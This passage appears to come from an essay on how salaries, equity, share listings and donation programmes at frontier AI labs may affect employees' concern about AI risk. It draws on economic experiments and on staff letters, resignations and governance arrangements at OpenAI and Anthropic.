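Employers can also weaken the motivating effect of a good cause without paying anyone more. In *Intentions for Doing Good Matter for Doing Well*, Cassar and Meier (2021) hired workers through an Italian firm and offered some of them donations to charity as an incentive. When the firm seemed to be using the donations to get more work out of people, they backfired compared with donations that had no such purpose. Ordinary bonuses didn't have this problem, presumably because workers expect a firm to pay bonuses to get more work. The reaction was strongest among workers who cared least about the charity and seem to have treated the donations mainly as a sign of what kind of employer they had.

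*Hidden Benefits of Reward* reports a field experiment in which motivational talk raised performance only when combined with performance pay, and the pay lowered performance when offered without the talk. Altman's 2025 memo to OpenAI's researchers similarly combined the two, praising missionaries and then the company's stock.

The experiments' results may differ because workers had different beliefs about the employer's motives. Staff have reason to believe what a lab says about its mission if it holds back a profitable model, and reason to doubt it if the lab mentions humanity mainly when asking them to work through the weekend before a release. Those who doubt it could then work less hard or leave because they have lost trust in the employer, which is easy to mistake for a loss of concern about AI.

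### How lab pay compares

The experiments differ too much to give a single rule, but crowding out is more likely under some conditions than others.

| | More likely | Less likely | At a frontier lab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What earns the reward | A single act, such as solving one puzzle | Fixed pay, whatever the result | Mostly salary and shares that vest over time |
| Size | A few cents, or 1% of donations | Enough to be worth the effort | Very large |
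| How people see the reward | As an attempt to control them | As praise, or as a surprise | Varies, and a large unvested grant may feel controlling |
| The task | Something people enjoy or think is their duty | Something dull | Often both enjoyable and a duty |
| Interests of the two sides | In conflict | The same | In conflict when caution costs revenue |

The first row is the most reassuring for labs. In Gneezy and Rustichini's summary of the early psychology experiments, people who received a fixed sum regardless of performance kept their interest. A safety researcher's salary is similar, because it doesn't change when they raise a concern or let one go. A lab that started paying a bonus per concern, or fining staff for missing one, would lose this protection.

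However, promotions and new share grants do depend on performance. If managers reward people who help ship models quickly, staff may come to see speed as the purpose of the job. The puzzle experiments would be a fair comparison for that part of their pay, though a yearly review ties pay to performance much more loosely than a dollar for each solution does.

High pay can keep people working hard after their own interest has faded, so their effort doesn't show that they are still interested. Students who earned a shekel per answer did better on the test than those who earned nothing extra, but nobody checked whether they enjoyed it more or would have carried on for free. At a lab, high pay could keep a safety researcher working long hours for years, whether or not the researcher still cared about the results.

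Equity is hard to place in the table because every employee's wealth depends on how well the company does. Dana, the evaluator with $40 million in shares, might keep quiet about a dangerous model to protect their price. Her silence would be an ordinary response to an incentive and wouldn't show that she had stopped caring. It would show crowding out only if she stayed quiet even after selling all her shares, when speaking up would no longer cost her anything.

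Chao's explanation of the thank-you gifts, that they distract donors from their reasons for giving, may apply to lab staff better than most of the results do. A share price that updates every few seconds might similarly distract staff from their reasons for joining. The distraction need not make them care less, and they might think as clearly as ever about the danger from AI once reminded of it.

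More fundamentally, nearly all the experiments measured interest in a task or willingness to help, and a researcher can lose either and still be just as worried about AI. Neither time spent on a puzzle nor hours spent in the office measures that worry.

The experiments give labs good reason to avoid small payments for individual acts of caution. They give much less support to the idea that a high salary makes people care less. Whether years of wealth have that effect remains open, because none of the experiments lasted years or involved wealth.

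### Why nobody has tested pay this high

A normal experiment with $10 million payments would be too expensive to run. To have a good chance of detecting a drop in concern of 0.3 standard deviations, a researcher would need about 175 people in each of two groups, and paying one group would cost $1.75 billion. Puzzle experiments often pay about a dollar per solution because that is what a university can afford.

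A lab could fund an experiment on this out of compensation it already gives, but it couldn't easily make the test fair. Staff would soon discover that only half of them had received fortunes, and the other half would probably leave for a rival. The experiment would also test whether the lab's own pay system made its safety staff less worried, and the lab might not want to publish the result. Deci stopped paying people for puzzles to see what they did without the money, but a lab couldn't take back fortunes it had already given.

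Funding rounds have accidentally created something close to an experiment. A $2 million Anthropic grant from mid-2025 could be worth $39 million or $14 million at the listing price, depending on whether the company priced it before or after a jump in its valuation. Employees who started a few weeks before or after such a jump probably cared about AI equally when they accepted the job. If the earlier group were now less worried about AI, their extra money would be a plausible cause.

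The comparison would be imperfect because some recruits, perhaps those who cared more about money, may have hurried to sign before the price rose. The difference between $14 million and $39 million may also matter much less than the difference between $14 million and nothing. But Anthropic already knows who joined when and at what price, so it would only need to add an anonymous survey.

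## What staff did when money and concern conflicted

Several times since 2023, staff at frontier labs have had to choose publicly between the value of their shares and something they said they cared about. These choices are harder to interpret than the results of an experiment, because they weren't randomly assigned and several motives often favored the same action. But they show what staff at actual labs did when a lot of money was at stake.

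### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board ran a nonprofit whose duty was to humanity, so in principle it could sacrifice the company's value for the mission. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to quit and join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman got his job back on Tuesday night.

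The staff had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer for their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value early that year. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale had been in its final stages. Staff had not yet received the money, and Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" unless Altman returned. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* adds that some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero.

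A typical OpenAI employee had a base salary of $300,000 or more and equity worth $2 million over four years, according to Best of AI's summary of a Business Insider investigation. If OpenAI had granted that equity at its early 2023 value, it would have been worth about $6 million at the sale price, though most would not have vested.

The financial reading is that staff signed the open letter because only Altman's return could save the share sale. Some of their later comments support this. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) reports that staff disliked the idea of moving to Microsoft partly because of its culture and partly because they would have lost money. A former employee reportedly called the threat to leave a bluff. The threat worked, and Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the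 sale was back on track within days.

Signers who meant their threat to resign also had some protection. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Microsoft had also verbally agreed to match their pay, though some signers doubted it would. Salesforce's chief executive offered to match the pay of any researcher who resigned. Signing was therefore a fairly safe way to protect a large sum of money.

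Loyalty could also explain the letter. Many employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people," and Altman answered several of them with hearts. The board had fired a popular boss without giving staff a clear reason, and they might have wondered how it would treat them. The signers also complained that the directors had told managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". A director could have meant this as a description of the nonprofit's duty, but the staff stood to lose everything they had worked on.

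Others signed under pressure from colleagues, according to Wccftech. Suppose an employee expects to lose $1 million if Altman stays away. Once 700 people have signed, one more name might raise the chance of his return by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is worth $100 to the employee. Being one of 23 holdouts when he comes back could hurt the employee far more than losing $100. Money might therefore have motivated the people who started the letter, while the last few hundred may have signed because of pressure.

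Many staff also believed in the work and thought that building powerful AI was the mission. The board gave them no evidence that Altman had put anyone in danger. Its replacement for him, Emmett Shear, had long argued for more caution, and employees who wanted slower progress might have welcomed him. Yet Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter although he had helped to remove Altman. Jan Leike, who led a safety team with Sutskever, publicly called for the board to resign. Leike quit over safety six months later, so a person could support the revolt and still care about the danger.

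Almost everyone signed the letter, so it is less informative than it looks. An early engineer with millions of dollars at stake and someone hired that October with nothing vested almost certainly both signed. The episode is good evidence that staff will defend the company's value when nobody gives them a strong reason not to, but we can infer little from it about what they would have done if the board had shown them a dangerous model.

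### What OpenAI asked people to sign when they left

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Anyone who refused risked losing even vested equity. Piper later published documents showing that the company could also exclude former employees from tender offers, which were almost their only way to sell their shares. Exclusion could make the shares nearly worthless to them for years.

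Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence. He refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement for departing staff, even though he expected refusing to cost him about $1.7 million, or roughly 85% of his family's wealth.

His refusal is some of the best evidence for the concern-first view. No rival was offering him money to speak or stay silent, and he was giving up most of what he owned, whereas a senior researcher who turns down a tenth million dollars is already rich. He did gain a reputation for integrity, but few people would give up $1.7 million for that.

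Jacob Hilton, a researcher who had left OpenAI the year before, made the opposite choice. After the revelations he wrote that he had signed only to keep his vested equity. Yet he had gone to work at an AI safety nonprofit, so he did care about the danger. The equity view is right about his decision on whether to speak but wrong about his choice of where to work.

The number of people who signed does not appear to have become public, and only a few are known to have refused. Because signers had to keep the agreement secret, outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had given up the right to voice them in exchange for money.

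OpenAI reversed its policy within about a week. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI told former staff that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and released most of them from the promise. Kokotajlo kept his shares, but he had made his decision when he thought they were gone.

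In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter asking labs to stop using such agreements where they concerned risk. In the letter, quoted by The Hill, they described themselves as "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Six did not give their names. Of the seven who did, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind still worked at a frontier lab. People with a job and unvested shares to lose were much less willing to be named. The equity view predicts this, but fear of being fired would have the same effect on someone with no shares.

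Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the letter as part of an older pattern at technology companies, in which idealistic employees meet obstacles and speak out, and the company then dissolves their team and says its work is now everyone's job.

### Where people went when they left over safety

No one has a complete list of safety resignations. The people known to have resigned gave up very different amounts of money, mostly because of where they went next.

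| Who | What they left | What they did next | Likely effect on pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Founded a forecasting nonprofit | Much lower |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Joined Anthropic | Similar |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Joined Anthropic, then the start-up Thinking Machines | Similar |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI, October 2024 | Independent policy research | Much lower |
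| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Hoped to study poetry | Much lower |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Left the industry | Much lower |

When Leike left OpenAI, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" (Fortune 2024). He then joined Anthropic, which he thought took safety more seriously. Mission sorting predicts this move, but it is weak evidence of how much money he would have given up, because it may well have made him richer. Nobody could have known in May 2024 how much the two companies' values would rise. Investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion early in 2024 and at $1.5 trillion when it listed, more than eighty times as much. OpenAI's value rose about fifteenfold between the 2023 share sale and November 2026. Individual shares at both companies rose by less.

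Schulman's case is less clear. He had been at OpenAI for almost nine years and helped launch ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2024). He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, but also said OpenAI had supported that work. Researchers who leave a lab out of concern can still do very well financially. Sutskever left in the same month as Leike and founded Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $32 billion within a year.

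The people who left for low pay, or none, are more informative. Brundage, who advised OpenAI on how ready it was for artificial general intelligence, left after six years there (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). One reason he gave was that it was hard to be impartial about an organization while working for it. He had presumably earned a good deal of equity by then, so his departure equally supports the view that concern comes first and the view that wealth frees people to act.

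Coxon had far less money to rely on from Anthropic, since he left two months before his first shares there would have vested. If his grant was worth $2 million over four years at the share price when he joined, waiting would have earned him the first six months' worth, or $250,000. Someone merely tired of the job would probably have waited. Leaving when he did also made his warning more credible.

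According to *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026), the whistleblower's complaint was that the pressure of the race would lead people to cut corners, though he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat competitors. He was giving up a fortune, but his OpenAI equity meant he was not risking poverty.

The day after Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Stanciuc describes the two men as caught in the same trap, in which anyone who stops hands the lead to whoever worries least. Hubinger, who stayed, thought this was a good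 enough reason to continue, but Coxon no longer did.

Equity could have influenced Hubinger's conclusion, but nothing he wrote suggests that it made the danger seem smaller to him. He was a senior employee of a company about to list its shares, and he told the public that its product might kill them and that the company had no solution. At least in his case, this counts against the view that pay makes staff less concerned. If equity affected his judgment, it affected what he thought he should do about the danger, which is harder to check.

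Some departures that resemble these had other causes. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* describes a researcher who quit after two years because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT could manipulate users. In the same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a safety executive who opposed the release of AI erotica. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denied. Roytburg's *'I'm just stuck'* (2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he thought AI labs were hugely overvalued. He was stuck with $700,000 of equity that he considered overpriced.

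David Robinson's exit was more typical. He led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, then resigned and argued in The Atlantic that labs should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

### What the letters of 2026 cost their signers

The largest protest by number of people was *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter released on 28 July 2026. Its signers asked the US government to back an international way of slowing AI development. They warned that AI research might soon speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept each company from slowing down alone.

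Reports give different totals because the list grew from 1,134 names on the first day to 1,324 later, the figure Willison gives. Most lab employees did not sign. The signatories worked at several companies, and their total equaled only a quarter of Anthropic's staff in November.

Signing the letter took little courage, because employees who signed were mostly agreeing with their bosses and posed little risk to the share price. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios.

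Even so, nearly a quarter of the first day's signers, 267 people, were anonymous in the copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. They can't have feared their chief executives' disapproval of the letter itself. Some may have worried about future employers or the government, particularly if they were in the United States on a visa, and others may have disliked publicity.

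A few signers went further in their comments. Schulman wanted labs to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race" and that nobody was willing to stop alone. Comments like these, with a name and an employer attached, are better evidence of concern than the signatures. Only 70 people had left a comment by the end of the first day.

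Earlier in the year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed a letter urging limits on military AI. Anthropic had rejected the Pentagon's terms, while Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to accept them. The signers wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

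This letter asked more of the signers' own employers, because they would have to refuse a customer that a rival had already refused. The direct financial cost would still have been small. The Pentagon's 2025 contracts with AI labs were worth up to $200 million each, or 0.04% of OpenAI's $500 billion valuation that autumn. If losing such a contract had cut the share price in proportion, an employee with $10 million in shares would have lost up to $4,000. Angering the government, as Anthropic had done, could have cost the companies much more.

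### Whether scarce skills make protest cheap

Curi (2026) writes in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that by October, a small group of elite researchers had become nearly as influential in the AI safety debate as Altman or Amodei. Labs can't build better models without these researchers, and there are very few of them. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

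Staff's best-known success involved Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against candidates who want stricter rules for AI (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Some researchers criticized the group openly, and at the end of September Brockman dropped plans to give a further $25 million. Lovely (2026) recounts the dispute from internal Slack messages in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*.

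Researchers also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to supporting it. The company had recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. The researchers may be claiming too much credit. OpenAI said its positions depend on what it sees in its own technology, and people close to the labs told Curi that executives were also responding to public anger about AI and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable.

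On 1 October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Whether or not the allegations were true, their colleagues could see that a researcher's job was not completely safe.

Being fired can cost an employee money even if a rival lab would hire them. When Mira's lab went public, she had 75,000 shares due to vest over the next eighteen months. They had been granted at $10 each and were now worth $60, so their total value had risen from $750,000 to $4.5 million. If the lab fired her for protesting, she would lose these shares. Another lab could soon match her salary, but if it gave her only $750,000 in shares to match the original value of her grant, she would still be $3.75 million worse off.

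Protest therefore loses the least money for stars, whom a rival will compensate in full, new employees, whose shares have not had time to rise, and long-serving employees, whose shares have vested. People in the middle of a large grant lose the most. Coxon was new, and Brundage was a long-serving employee. The researchers Curi describes are stars, and some of them also have favorable vesting schedules. People in Mira's position may be just as worried but are harder to find in the news.

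Protest that risks little is weak evidence of how much a person would sacrifice, but it can still change what a lab does. Executives who believe that their best researchers might leave over safety have a commercial reason to be careful, even if nobody leaves. But scarce researchers have this power only if they would work for another lab. Coxon gave up his bargaining position as well as his job when he left the industry.

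The Next Web's reporting suggests that sought-after people move easily for reasons other than money or concern. Lilian Weng, who had led safety work at OpenAI before co-founding Thinking Machines, left that start-up in July 2026 and was back at OpenAI within days. The Next Web says researchers like her also want computing power, influence and freedom to work in their own way.

### Whether unvested shares hold people in place

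It is hard to test whether people stay for their unvested shares, because companies give the largest grants to the people they most want to keep. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2018) used a change in American accounting rules to test this. In 2005 a new rule was about to make companies count unvested stock options as an expense, and many avoided the charge by letting the options vest early. Their chief executives could then quit without losing those options, although nothing else about the job had changed. More of them left voluntarily, so the unvested options had been keeping some of them in their jobs.

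Chief executives may not behave like researchers, but *The Option to Quit* (Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep, 2018) studied companies that gave options to a large part of their staff. Fewer employees left in the years after a large grant, but in the third year departures rose by about as much as they had fallen in total, so the options mostly delayed exits.

Delays like this could mislead anyone who counts resignations at a lab. Suppose ten worried researchers would normally leave each year, but a large grant reduces this to five a year for three years. When the grant vests, the fifteen who waited leave along with that year's ten. A newspaper would report an exodus of 25 people over safety, even if nothing at the lab had become more dangerous that year. It might also have taken the low number of resignations in earlier years as a sign that staff were content.

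Neither study looked at workers who cared about a mission, and in Barigozzi and Burani's model a grant changes only the decisions of people who are nearly undecided. But lab shares have risen so fast that a grant can end up worth ten or twenty times what the company intended, which would keep people from leaving even if they were far from undecided when they received it. Labs also tend to give new grants before the old ones run out, so an employee may never reach a date when leaving costs nothing. Ho's case shows the opposite effect, since shares do little to keep someone who thinks the price is wrong.

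Labs could run a better test with records they already have, by comparing when safety staff resigned with when their shares vested. If resignations cluster just after vesting dates, equity determines at least the timing of departures, but if they cluster after alarming test results or broken promises, regardless of the vesting schedule, concern determines it. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

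### The people whom nobody hears from

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who did something visible. Suppose 500 people at a lab are seriously worried about AI. Ten resign and explain why, forty criticize the company openly, and 450 carry on working. If 400 of those 450 stay because they think they can do the most good there and 50 because of their shares, concern mostly determines what these staff do; if the numbers are reversed, money does. The public would read about the same ten resignations and forty critics in both cases.

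Hubinger is unusual because he stayed and said publicly how bad he thought the situation was. Most people who stay don't need to explain why, and an employee who stays for the money has a strong incentive to give Hubinger's explanation. Some may not know whether they are staying for the money or for the reason Hubinger gave.

The table of departures also leaves out people who left quietly. A researcher who moves to a government institute for a fifth of the pay, and says nothing because of friends at the old lab, may have made a larger sacrifice than anyone in the table. Others may have kept quiet because of an agreement like OpenAI's. Counting only public resignations therefore misses some people who gave up money out of concern, and probably makes such decisions seem more dramatic than they usually are.

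An anonymous survey could ask worried employees whether they would resign if all their shares vested tonight. Those who stay for the work should answer no. The survey could find some of those who stay at least partly for the money, because they would answer yes. Nobody outside the lab knows how many of them there are.

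## What happens when staff can sell their shares

By 17 May 2027, most of Anthropic's staff will be free to sell every share they have earned. If wealth frees people to act on what they believe, concern about AI should then become easier to see. A researcher with enough cash to live on can refuse a piece of work, resign, take a charity job at a fifth of the pay, or fund a project that no lab would take on. Some earlier departures fit this view. Brundage left OpenAI after six years to do independent research, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic grant while he still owned shares in OpenAI.

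On this view, a lab that makes its staff rich also makes them harder to control, because another bonus or the threat of losing a salary means little to someone who already has $40 million.

### How much freedom another $10 million buys

Economists often assume that the value of wealth grows with its natural logarithm, so that every doubling is worth the same however rich the person already is. A further $10 million raises the logarithm by ln(11/1), or about 2.4, for someone with $1 million, and by ln(50/40), or about 0.22, for someone with $40 million. It is therefore worth about eleven times as much to the poorer person.

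Losses work in a similar way, but only if they are fixed sums. The table gives the fall in ln(wealth) for two people, ignoring tax.

| What happens | With $1 million | With $40 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resigning costs them $500,000 | 0.69 | 0.01 |
| The share price falls 30%, and all their wealth is in shares | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| The share price falls 30%, after they have sold three-quarters of their shares | 0.08 | 0.08 |

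The first row supports the idea that wealth gives people freedom, since giving up $500,000 hurts the richer person about 55 times less. But the second row shows no advantage, because a fall in the share price takes the same proportion of both fortunes. If Dana, the evaluator with $40 million in shares, values a safer decision at 0.1 on this scale, she will give up $500,000 for it but won't accept a 30% fall in the price. Once she has sold three-quarters of her shares, she will accept both.

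Wealth frees employees from depending on their salary and next grant, but they still depend on the share price until they sell. Until the lock-up ends, Anthropic's richest employees depend much less on their salary and grants than on the share price.

### Why rich people may not feel free

A person's freedom also depends on what they spend. If Mira ends up with $4 million after tax and spends $100,000 a year, she can live for 40 years without working, even if she earns nothing on her savings. If she buys a house for $2.5 million and gets used to spending $250,000 a year, her money lasts six years. The house might be a sensible purchase, but she gives up most of her independence by buying it.

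People also judge their wealth by what their colleagues have. In *Inequality at Work*, Card, Mas and colleagues (2012) told a random group of University of California employees about a website that listed everyone's pay. Those who earned less than the typical colleague in similar work became less satisfied and more inclined to look for another job, while those who earned more became no happier. An Anthropic employee whose mid-2025 grant was worth $14 million at the listing is rich by almost any standard, but may feel poor beside a colleague who signed slightly earlier and has $39 million. That employee may stay for another grant to catch up.

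Selling shares doesn't remove every source of bias, either. The Anthropic employee who thought friends and a high-status job biased them more than equity did would still have both after selling. Spending five years among people who think that building frontier models is right can also keep influencing someone after they sell.

### What people do after a windfall

Lottery wins help show how wealth affects work because winners are chosen at random. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues compared Swedish lottery players who had won prizes of different sizes. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1% of the prize and stayed lower for years. The fall was similar across sex, age and education.

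A 1% effect is small. For a $10 million windfall, it would mean earning about $100,000 a year less, or an eighth of a mid-level lab package of $850,000. Most of the Swedish prizes were far smaller than $10 million, so this estimate is not very reliable. American winners reacted more strongly. Golosov, Graber and colleagues found in *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth and Unearned Income* that each extra dollar a year of unearned income reduced earnings by about 50 cents, and by more in households that already earned a lot.

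These studies are evidence against the idea that rich staff will all stop working, but they provide little evidence about whether people change what they work *for*. They measure earnings, which fall both when a researcher leaves a lab for a safety nonprofit and when a researcher retires.

Stock market listings come closer to the situation at Anthropic, but companies that list differ from those that don't. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American firms that listed with firms that filed to list and then withdrew. Firms often withdraw when the Nasdaq index falls soon after they file, and those falls have little to do with the quality of the firms' research. Bernstein used these market swings to separate the effect of listing from existing differences between the firms.

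After going public, firms lost more of their skilled inventors. The inventors who stayed produced less important patents, as measured by later citations, and the quality of the firms' own innovation fell by roughly 40%. The firms partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other companies' technology.

Wealth may free people to leave, which would explain the departures, but it less easily explains the decline among those who stayed. They may have relaxed once they were rich, or their managers may have steered them toward safer projects that shareholders could understand. Bernstein found smaller effects where the chief executive's position was more secure, which supports the second explanation. That finding might also be good news for Anthropic's researchers, since the co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote.

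*Going Entrepreneurial?* (Babina, Ouimet and Zarutskie, 2017) used a similar method with US Census records to track where employees went. Listing caused more employees to leave for start-ups but no more to leave for established firms, probably because their shares had made them rich enough to take a risk. This is the best evidence for the fourth view, because it shows people using new wealth to do something they had apparently already wanted to do. But these employees wanted to start or join a company. An AI researcher freed in the same way might found a safety institute or another frontier lab.

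Windfalls may also change some beliefs. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) surveyed 342 American lottery winners. Those who had won more were more hostile to inheritance taxes, but their broader views about inequality hardly differed. If lab staff are similar, becoming rich might turn them against a rule that would hit their own shares well before it changed how dangerous they think AI is.

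### What Anthropic's staff have pledged to give

Staff can also act on their beliefs by giving their shares away. According to Canelakes, about half of Anthropic's employees take part in its equity donation program. The company matches donations three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones. Canelakes also cites TechCrunch's estimates that, at $95 a share, employees have pledged about $23 billion and the company's match will add roughly $53 billion.

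These two estimates imply an average match of about 2.3 to 1. If every pledge is matched at one of the two rates, about two-thirds of the pledged stock must come from early employees, who get the higher rate.

The $23 billion that staff are giving up is about 15% of Anthropic's total charitable commitments, which TechCrunch put at $156 billion. The largest part of that total is a fund that the company endowed with 5% of its shares, described in Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). Neither that fund nor the match cost any employee much, since all shareholders bear the expense. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* covers the program from the shareholders' side. The co-founders have separately made revocable pledges to give away 80% of their equity.

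They may be giving up less than that, because the match and the tax system both reduce what it costs them to give. With a three-to-one match, a charity receives $4 for every $1 an employee donates. Someone who values a dollar for the charity as much as 30 cents for themselves would donate, since the $4 is worth $1.20 to them. With a one-to-one match they would not, because the charity would receive $2, which is worth only 60 cents to them.

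Tax further lowers the cost of donating shares. An early employee in California who bought shares for almost nothing and has held them for more than a year could owe about 37% of the gain in tax if they sold, leaving them with about $630,000 from a $1 million sale. If they donated the shares instead, they would owe no tax on the gain, and the deduction could save them up to about $350,000 in federal tax if they had enough income to use it.

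| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| What the employee would have kept by selling $1 million of shares | $630,000 |
| Federal tax saved by giving the shares away | $350,000 |
| What the gift really costs the employee | $280,000 |
| What charities receive with a three-to-one match | $4,000,000 |

On these assumptions, charities get about $14 for every dollar the employee gives up, so the gift is worth making even if the employee values a charity's dollar at only 7 cents. Giving away newly vested stock units costs more because the government taxes them as income when they vest. That leaves little untaxed gain, so a $1 million gift costs the employee about $650,000.

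Taking part in the program is therefore weak evidence of sacrifice, but the amount pledged is better evidence. The options and stock units employees held at the listing would be worth a little over $260 billion at $95 a share, and the pledges equal about 9% of that. If the participants own half of the total, they have pledged about a sixth of their stock on average. That is a large gift by most people's standards, though well below the half that the company matches at its higher rate.

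Even on terms this generous, not taking part may be weak evidence of a person's motives. Many Anthropic employees are new and may have nothing vested to give. Others may want to wait until they know how much money they need, or may prefer to support political work that doesn't qualify as charity. Some may not want the value of their gift to depend on Anthropic's success.

### When a pledge becomes a gift

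Many staff cannot sell or give away most of their shares before the spring, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Much of the $23 billion is therefore promised in shares that could lose half their value before staff can donate them.

Donated money may also take a while to reach charities. Anthropic works with firms that run donor-advised funds, which are accounts that hold charitable money until the donor recommends where to send it. A donor who puts shares into one permanently gives them up that day, but the fund doesn't have to pay out anything in a given year. Adam Nash, who runs one of the firms, told reporters that people working in AI "are giving now", though he has a business interest in saying so. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks the urgency of AI should make these donors give faster than earlier ones, but he notes that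 few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

OpenAI has nothing quite comparable for its staff. The Verge reported in November 2025 that the company had begun to let employees donate shares, but it doesn't appear to match their donations. Its charitable giving is mainly done through a foundation, which owned about a quarter of the company after the 2025 restructuring. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations. OpenAI's foundation gets richer regardless of what staff do with their own shares, so its size doesn't show what motivates them.

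### When safety groups live on lab shares

A nonprofit that wants labs to slow down might soon get most of its money from people who own shares in one. For example, a safety group might spend $10 million a year, with $6 million coming from donors' accounts that still hold Anthropic shares. If Anthropic paused on the group's advice and its share price fell by 30%, the group's income would drop by $1.8 million. It would lose the same amount if an accident caused the same fall, which is probably when the world would most need its work.

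Donors can fix part of this by selling the shares as soon as the account receives them. The company's match is in non-voting Class N stock, but this converts into ordinary shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A charity therefore doesn't have to keep it.

Even after staff sell their shares, gratitude can bias the groups they fund. A group that hopes for another gift from Anthropic's staff next year may soften a report on Anthropic this year, perhaps without noticing. But hundreds of employees with different opinions are harder to offend all at once than a single foundation, and some would fund sharp criticism of their own employer. The risk is greatest for small groups with one or two large donors on the same team at a lab.

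Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), have already faced a version of this problem as early investors in Anthropic. AsiaOne reports that they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they wouldn't profit from it personally. That removes their own financial interest, but the nonprofit will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

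Charities that keep their shares won't necessarily gain a say in the company, either. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the listing documents include two irrevocable agreements giving Dario Amodei the votes of charitable shareholders.

### The vote that staff can't sell

Staff get a limited vote through a special stock, called Class E in Anthropic's filing, and the co-founders get none of it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the matters this vote covers as "specified protections".

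One of these matters is a dispute over who sits on the board. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the co-founders' special share is enough to elect three of the seven directors, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four. The trust is a small group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, whose job is to help keep it to its mission. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), the board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or the trust's decision to remove that director without cause. The staff then vote on the decision.

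A single seat matters because the trust has a majority of only one. If staff sided with the committee, the trust would have a free choice of only three of the seven directors. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also sees the trust as a body more for good governance than for AI safety, so a vote against it wouldn't necessarily be a vote against caution.

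Staff can't start this process themselves, and they vote on the seat only if the trustees and the committee disagree. Nothing suggests that they can use Class E to stop a release or order a pause, so it offers little to an employee who wants to object to a particular model.

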